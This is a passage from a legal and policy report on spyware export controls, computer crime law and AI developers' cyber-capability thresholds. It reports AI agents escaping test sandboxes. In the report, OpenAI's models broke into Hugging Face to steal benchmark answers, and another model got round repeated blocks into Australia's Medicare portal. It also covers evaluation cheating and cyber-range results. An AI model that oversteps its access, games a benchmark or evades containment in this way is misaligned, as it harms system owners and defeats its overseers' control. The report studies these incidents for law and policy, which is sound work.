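Britain and France started a separate diplomatic effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. Its founding declaration (Pall Mall Process, 2024) recognizes a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of commercial hacking tools, so it aims to restrain the market rather than abolish it. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) explains that the process covers spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire, but not tools that governments develop themselves.

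Twenty-seven countries have signed the Pall Mall Process's non-binding April 2025 code for states. Supporters promise to use export controls to limit irresponsible use of hacking tools, according to Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026). But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* notes that the code does not ban governments from buying high-risk spyware or require them to tell software makers about zero-days they buy or exploit.

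Guidelines for commercial hacking firms followed on 11 November 2026. Fourteen of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Greece, where Panagiotopoulos reports significant spyware abuses, did not (Dnews, *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*).

The guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build in safeguards and watch for abuse. They also ask companies to halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, a lower threshold than the positive knowledge Article 5 requires. But the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties. Civil society groups had wanted mandatory kill switches (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN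 human rights rapporteur quoted by Panagiotopoulos, sees the whole process as an acceptance of spyware that will encourage governments to use it.

There is little sign that these measures have shrunk the trade. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, in 2025 spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, found little evidence that signatories of the code for states had changed their behaviour. Seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany, still had spyware companies or their infrastructure on their territory.

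These findings show that the market survived the controls, but not how large it would have been without them. Estimating that would require data on sales that governments refused or companies never attempted. Brockmann recommends publishing licence approvals and denials to improve oversight. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, whom Starks quotes, says there is still no clear way to track what countries are doing.

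### Cheaper zero-days

Spyware vendors need new zero-days because software makers keep fixing the flaws that vendors exploit. Few vendors have had the skill to find flaws in systems such as Apple's iOS, and the Atlantic Council argues that this difficulty has partly restrained the market. It expects AI to weaken that restraint in three ways.

With AI, existing vendors can produce more at lower cost, and sanctions are less likely to make them unprofitable because they have less money to recoup. New vendors need less capital to start. Buyers need less expertise, so more of them can operate the tools, and some governments may build their own. As evidence of wider use, the Atlantic Council cites Coruna and DarkSword, two iOS exploit kits that reached organized criminals and others outside the usual vendor market. It gives no evidence that AI produced either kit, so these cases are evidence that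 exploits are spreading, but not that AI is the cause.

The Wassenaar entries cover the software that delivers and commands exploits, but have never covered the exploits themselves. Export law therefore did not create the scarcity of exploits that AI is now reducing. The delivery and command software still takes work to build and run. If a government uses a model to write both the exploits and this software, it buys nothing from a foreign spyware vendor, so there is no sale for an official to license or a company to vet.

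### Is a general-purpose model "specially designed"?

A model that writes working exploits performs the "generation" of intrusion software described in the Wassenaar entry. Most of those exploits would count as intrusion software, since a working exploit has usually defeated some protection. It is less clear that the model is "specially designed or modified" for this purpose, as the entry requires. Mythos Preview gained the skill without being built for it, and a general coding model is not specially designed for surveillance under the EU's main-purpose reading. BIS's 2022 answers do not discuss AI models, but their emphasis on tools built to launch exploits also suggests that a general coding model would fall outside the entry.

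The answer could change once someone adapts the model. A developer who fine-tunes it to write exploits that evade detection has arguably modified it to generate them. A harness that uses the model to break into systems and control the malware it leaves there looks much like the command software the entry was written for. If the harness only finds and reports flaws, it is closer to a vulnerability scanner and probably falls outside the entry. The Council of the European Union's guidelines support looking at the whole system. Under them, an ordinary camera is not a cyber-surveillance item, but a system that combines it with AI could be.

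The controls also depend on how the customer gets access to the model. If a US provider keeps the model on its own servers, BIS's reasoning about remote penetration testing suggests that a foreign customer's use is not an export of the software. The finished exploit is not a controlled item either. An unpublished explanation of how to develop an exploit might be controlled, because the entries cover technical knowledge, but not if the customer needs it to get a flaw fixed. The provider would then have to know who was asking and why before the model answered. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the US exemption for published software would seem to exempt the model from the rule.

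If general-purpose models are outside the entry, governments could delete "specially designed" and control any software able to generate intrusion software. The change would cover every frontier model with that ability, including those that companies use to repair their own code, and so repeat the problem of 2015 on a larger scale. It would also need consensus among the Wassenaar states. SIPRI thought even a much narrower addition, for tools that locate mobile phones, was unlikely in the near future because of political divisions.

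A catch-all control based on end use would avoid rewriting the list, but it depends on what the seller knows. A model provider may have millions of customers whose purposes it cannot check individually. A government can also act alone and restrict particular models by name, as in the June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

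## Computer crime law and attacks by autonomous agents

Export controls apply when somebody sells or ships a hacking tool. Criminal law applies to the break-in itself and, in many countries, to making or supplying a tool for one. The test for access is authority, and the test for tools is mainly purpose. Both kinds of offence also require a guilty state of mind. This requirement became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems that no person had told them to attack.

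### Access and authority

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Its central offences cover anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization". Some also cover anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information they have no right to obtain or alter.

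In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act, because people exceed authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Van Buren was entitled to access the licence-plate records, so his corrupt reason for doing so was irrelevant under this statute. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether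 a contract or policy can too.

Lack of authority is not enough for a conviction, because each offence also has a mental element.

| CFAA offence | What the defendant must intend or know | What must result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access | The defendant obtains information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and yields something of value |
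| (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission of code or commands, and intent to cause damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access, and recklessness about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | Damage and loss |

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department rules under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized work by US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, so the government's permission can replace that of the computer's owner.

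A security researcher who probes a company's server uninvited has no authority, however helpful the motive. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith research, which it defines as work done solely to test for or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. This makes purpose relevant again, but only at the prosecutor's discretion. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it. Portugal gave researchers firmer protection in December 2025 by adding an exemption to its cybercrime law. The exemption covers people who look for flaws only to improve security, seek no profit beyond their normal pay and immediately report what they find.

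### Tools made for crime

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires states to criminalize making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person intends it to be used for one. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive design would be nearly impossible to prove. They also decided against covering every program that a criminal might use. The article excludes tools for the authorized testing or protection of a computer system, and states may opt out of most of its provisions.

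Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has nearly the same wording and the same exclusion. Another article of the UN treaty encourages states to recognize the contribution of security researchers, but only as far as their own law allows, so it gives researchers no defence in court.

Britain's version of the offence doesn't depend on what a tool was designed for. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article intending that someone use it in a computer offence, and anyone who supplies one believing that such use is likely. The second rule is awkward for sellers of dual-use tools, because a seller with thousands of customers can expect a few to be criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service softens this rule with guidance that tells prosecutors to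 consider whether the tool has legitimate sales channels and wide legitimate use.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2007, covers programs whose purpose is the commission of certain data offences. Several users of security tools, including a company manager and a university teacher, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section made them criminals. In May 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because the section, properly read, posed no real risk to them. A program suitable for such offences qualifies only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing them. That intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. Even a tester who obtains real malware to check a client's defences commits no offence, because the tester isn't preparing a crime.

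A general coding model that can write exploits falls outside the German and Budapest offences because nobody designed it mainly for that use. It probably falls outside the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software for much the same reason. A developer who retrained the model for break-ins and advertised it on a criminal forum would probably commit an offence under all these laws. The British rule on suppliers is less certain, because a model provider may well believe that some customer will misuse the model, although the prosecution guidance weighs against a charge. The CFAA has no equivalent offence for programs, and its trafficking offence covers only passwords and similar information.

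### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and notified law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

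Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attack vulnerable software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models got out through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

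OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller account. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They had shared discoveries on an improvised message board, mostly about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, a group of 198 out of 898. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

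### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had given the ExploitGym agents something to attack, but the agent that broke into an Australian government website had an ordinary research task. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team was using an internal model on 18 June to gather information about public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the model found another way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It reached public and non-public files and wrote files to the internal server.

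Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email from OpenAI to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. The email said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell the agency until 10 September, through an address for tip-offs from the public.

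Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations during security tests, and a Meta model hacked another company. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, warns against treating such events as one problem, because the control failures differed. It notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions, and an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, all happened during evaluations, not normal commercial use. A rule that applied only to deployed products would therefore not have covered them.

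### Whose intent?

Most elements of the basic access offence, (a)(2), are easy to establish in the Hugging Face incident. The servers count as protected computers, the agents obtained information from them, and the owner had not given permission. The systems were also closed to the agents under Van Buren's "gates-up-or-down" test, since they needed exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to get in.

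Anyone could use the Medicare portal to get its published statistics, but not its internal files. The relevant Australian offence, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, covers unauthorized access to restricted data. As in the United States, the defendant must intend the access, and must also know that it is unauthorized.

One option is to attribute the required intent to the model. In reasoning logs that OpenAI published, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. A note like that from a human suspect would help prosecutors prove intent. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* discusses an article in the legal publication Above the Law that treats the models as having the intent. The post rejects this because it would amount to granting an agent personhood. The CFAA's wording supports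 the objection. It applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and federal law's general definition of that word includes individuals, companies and other associations but does not mention software.

Basing liability on the model's beliefs would also produce odd results. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they would have a better excuse than OpenAI's agents. But a configuration error gave Anthropic's models that access, which if anything counts against the people who set up the tests.

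Staff at the AI companies are no easier to charge. Johnson writes that no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or another frontier company directed or even suggested the attacks. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the case against OpenAI at a Senate hearing around the end of September. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would produce something like an indictment that included a confession. The comparison works for the conduct, but replacing the agent with an employee adds the one element that prosecutors lack, a state of mind that can be attributed to the company. US courts can attribute an employee's state of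 mind to the employer if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its models might do this. The argument fits future cases better than these, because OpenAI had not recorded the earlier Medicare breach when the Hugging Face intrusion began. Knowing that some agent may break in somewhere is also different from intending to enter a particular company's servers. A developer that runs billions of tests could be almost certain that a few will end in a break-in, and criminal law often treats near-certainty as knowledge. Whether near-certainty would also amount to intentional access under the CFAA is an open question.

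Intent is mostly not a difficulty when a person directs the agent. A criminal who sends an agent to steal data has the necessary intent, just as if the tool were an ordinary script. Disputes are more likely to be about authority. In March 2026, a US district court ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop its browser agent from helping Amazon users shop (Wu, 2026). The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that on 5 August an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim. The agents were acting for human customers, so the case doesn't settle who is responsible when nobody asked for the access. The same article reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when a program rather than a human causes an intrusion.

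### Recklessness and negligence

Some lawyers see a way around the problem in (a)(5)(B), the CFAA offence that mentions recklessness. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a client alert by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggests that a company could face liability under it for deliberately disabling a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to an outside network.

OpenAI's own account contains evidence of recklessness. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. It rebuilt the package server and resumed the cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between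 agents meant. A court would have to decide whether what one team knew counts as the company's knowledge.

But the provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. According to the blog post on Hugging Face, even the CFAA offences aimed at carelessness begin with deliberate entry. This is the better reading of the statute's wording, because "recklessly" applies to the damage and not to the access. British law has a similar gap. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers reckless impairment of a computer, but only by someone who knows that the act is unauthorized.

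A victim suing for negligence would not have to prove intent, only that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express reports that civil claims would most likely take this form, and that each new incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable. The CFAA also lets victims sue, and the Ballard Spahr lawyers think a victim might do so on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. That would be harder than an ordinary negligence claim because the victim would still have to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access, and the Act bars claims for the negligent design of software.

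Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that such an owner is responsible even without wanting the tiger to hurt anyone. The comparison may imply stricter liability than Nelson intends, because the common law generally makes keepers of wild animals liable even if they took every precaution. Courts have not applied that rule to AI agents. Under ordinary negligence law, capability would affect the duty of care, because a developer who knows that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws has reason to contain it more tightly than a weaker one.

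Such a suit needs a plaintiff. Hugging Face is the best-known victim, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

### Consumer protection law

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim. Some of the people Johnson interviewed think the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat an unauthorized hack by an agent as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developer. Neither category requires proof that the developer intended the harm.

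In August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 US states, all Republicans, told OpenAI to preserve documents, saying that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama then opened its own investigation. MLex (2026) quotes Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, who considers state laws on unfair or deceptive practices flexible and promising, and suggests that a state might build a false-advertising case.

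A false-advertising case would be about the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did, with the intrusion as evidence. It would be harder to bring such a case against a developer that had promised nothing about containment, even if its agents had caused more damage.

### New offences for developers and operators

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law presupposes a human who intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Naming the operator as the defendant solves only part of the problem, because prosecutors would still have to prove that a human intended the break-in if the offence required intentional access. Without that requirement,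 a company could be guilty even after taking every reasonable precaution. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

FBI director Kash Patel favours a narrower approach. He told Hawley at a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, and should not punish those whose lawful product a criminal later alters. This test of the designer's purpose resembles the rule for hacking tools, and it would exclude OpenAI, which built its models for general use. By September the FBI had announced no investigation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes AI-aided hacking an enforcement priority, but an executive order cannot remove an element that Congress wrote into an offence.

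Australia has gone furthest towards an offence that does not depend on intent. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. The same month, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them.

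Under the proposal, a court would consider what the company did to contain the model, which it can establish from records, instead of whether anyone had a guilty mind. Developers would need to know in advance which steps count as reasonable, and the planned AI safety regulator could specify these in its mandatory standards. As described, the offence covers the model's developer. In the Medicare case, the developer also ran the model, but a business that carelessly runs someone else's model would need a separate rule. Models with public weights would also need a separate rule, because their developers can't supervise the copies.

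The government also plans to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027. Until it passes, some victims may learn of a breach only if the developer tells them. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

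## Developers' cyber capability thresholds and how they are measured

Criminal law applies once a person or a model has broken into a computer. The largest AI developers also try to act earlier, by testing how well each new model can attack computers and comparing the results with a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before the company's own staff can use it. Developers set these thresholds voluntarily and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

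### The wording of the thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues collected the companies' definitions in January 2026 for *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The table covers version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A hardened target is a well-secured system. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools offer.

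| Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-secured critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human involved, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
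| Anthropic, cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | Further investigation, and consideration of tiered access |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Internal approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release |

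OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do by itself, while Google defines its threshold by the harm that follows, which makes Google's the closest of the three to a risk threshold. Anthropic's threshold covers only destructive attacks, so a model that was good only at stealing data quietly might not meet it.

Amazon and Microsoft also consider the attacker's skill. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, while Microsoft's threshold is based on how much a model helps people of low to medium skill. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as an automated attack on a hardened network. In January, xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold.

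None of the definitions in the table contains a number, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the uplift was "sufficient" or the hardened systems were "many". Jackson and colleagues add that company thresholds usually lack a specific threat model, an account of who would attack whom and how. The US government's own benchmark for covered frontier models is classified.

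### Models that have crossed

According to Akshay E in *Too dangerous for public?*, OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first model to do so. The company delayed public access and tightened its internal containment. OpenAI reports that it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, a safeguard that, unlike the threshold, depends on who is using the model.

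GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch in November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 without a comparable label. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that the company described the model as able to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. That description fits the zero-day example in Anthropic's definition and comes close to OpenAI's Critical level. A model's official status therefore depends partly on which company built it.

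Some of the evidence comes from outside testers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger, but these scores would make a poor threshold. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The failures at Elite level also leave some doubt about whether the Critical definition's criterion of exploits "of all severity levels" is met. The definition's alternative criterion, carrying out a new strategy from a high-level goal, has no such requirement.

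### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the same skills on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

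In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own. AISI couldn't draw a stronger conclusion because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

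Later that month AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures, which Riegler and colleagues cite, are 2 completions in 10 attempts on the same range. On separate expert-level tasks GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. (AISI's first report had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks.)

If a regulator had set a threshold of 25% on the range, Mythos Preview would have exceeded it and GPT-5.5 would not have. A threshold of 70% on the expert tasks would have reversed the result.

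Ten attempts are too few to support a line like that. A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. By the standard exact method, it runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 completions in 10 attempts, and from about 3% to 56% for 2 in 10. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the results can't show which model is better at completing the range.

The same uncertainty affects a single model near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 25% would pass, by completing at least three of ten runs, 47% of the time. A tester would need about 290 runs of each model to reliably tell a true rate of 30% from one of 20%, by the usual statistical standards. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so a test of that size would be expensive.

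The average number of steps completed is a better measure than the number of full completions because it also counts partial progress. But developers then have to decide how many steps count as dangerous, which they don't with a yes-or-no result.

### Checkpoints, budgets and cheating

AISI's later tests show how quickly a result can change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 now had 3 completions in 10 attempts. A company that tests one checkpoint and releases another under the same name may therefore have measured the wrong model.

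Results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. On the 32-step range, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

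AISI deliberately set a low token limit, although it understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon from the tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. A threshold expressed as a time horizon would need a fixed token budget, which a patient attacker could exceed.

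Models can also get high scores by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had the same problem in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, where agents looked for the benchmark's answers. Stealing the answers takes skill, but it may not be the skill the test was supposed to measure.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a harder range, a network with stronger security controls and, unlike "The Last Ones", no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

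The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate corporate, management and research domains, each with its own user accounts and permissions. The model started on a machine with network access but no login for any domain. It was told only to take control of the research domain by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

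| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Small samples are enough here because the 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74% to 100%, far above the success rate of a model that repeatedly fails. A threshold works well when one generation of models always fails a test and the next always passes, but works badly when several models pass some of the time.

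AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results are good evidence for the part of the definition about high-level goals, since the models received an objective and worked out the attack themselves, but weaker evidence about real, defended organizations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. One important Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, which also lacked the latest software patches, cloud services and real users.

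A mistake in the router's configuration also let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs don't show whether the models could have got through the outer defences as designed. In other ways the results may understate what the models can do, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

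### The NCSC's assessment

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. The summary states that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. He did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The test had no defenders, which made it easier than attacking a well-run company, but many companies don't have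 such defenders either.

Haigh advised organizations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, patch flaws within hours and take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new. He expects models with public weights to reach similar cyber skill during 2027, because they trail the frontier by four to six months.

### A small model in a large pipeline

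All these tests score a model, although the model and its harness attack the network together. Riegler and other Norwegian researchers tried to find out how much each contributes to the score.

They wrote a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code designed to look suspicious. They then used a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, in two set-ups.

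In the full pipeline, several copies of the model with different roles analysed the source code alongside a conventional search for suspicious text patterns. The pipeline then fed the program unusual inputs, some written by hand and some by the model, while a tool checked for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

In the other set-up, the researchers removed the handwritten inputs, the pattern search and the software that tidied up the model's labels. They counted a flaw as found only if the model pointed to the right line of code or wrote an input that crashed the program. The model pointed to two of the nine flaws and caused no crashes. Some of its inputs contained placeholder text instead of actual data.

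| Set-up | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Model alone, pointing to the right line | 2 of 9 |
| Model alone, confirmed by a crash | 0 of 9 |

Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the harness and the test procedure together. A report that credited the model with finding nine flaws would have been badly wrong. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake when an early version of the software read the names of the flaws from comments in the code and reported a perfect score.

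The experiment is narrow, and the researchers state most of its limits. They revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, so its full score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They didn't try a larger model, so they can't tell whether the model or the harness matters more. The full pipeline also relied mostly on conventional tools and handwritten inputs. The result shows that a test can overstate a weak model's contribution, but it doesn't show that a good harness can make a weak model dangerous.

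AgentFlow, a separate project that Riegler and colleagues cite, is better evidence that the harness matters. The same model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. Using an automated search for better harnesses, an open-weight model then found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the vendor confirmed all ten. That search used 192 graphics processors for a week, so a rule that ignored compute entirely would also miss a relevant factor.

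The model can make a large difference to results. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and its successor passed every completed run. A threshold that covered only known harnesses would therefore miss new models. OpenAI's definition of Critical partly allows for harnesses by referring to a "tool-augmented" model, but it doesn't specify which tools.

### Counting a refusal as a success

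Capability is only part of a release decision. A developer whose model crosses a threshold must also show that its safeguards work, usually by trying to jailbreak the model and counting how many attempts succeed. Riegler and colleagues tested that count in their other experiment.

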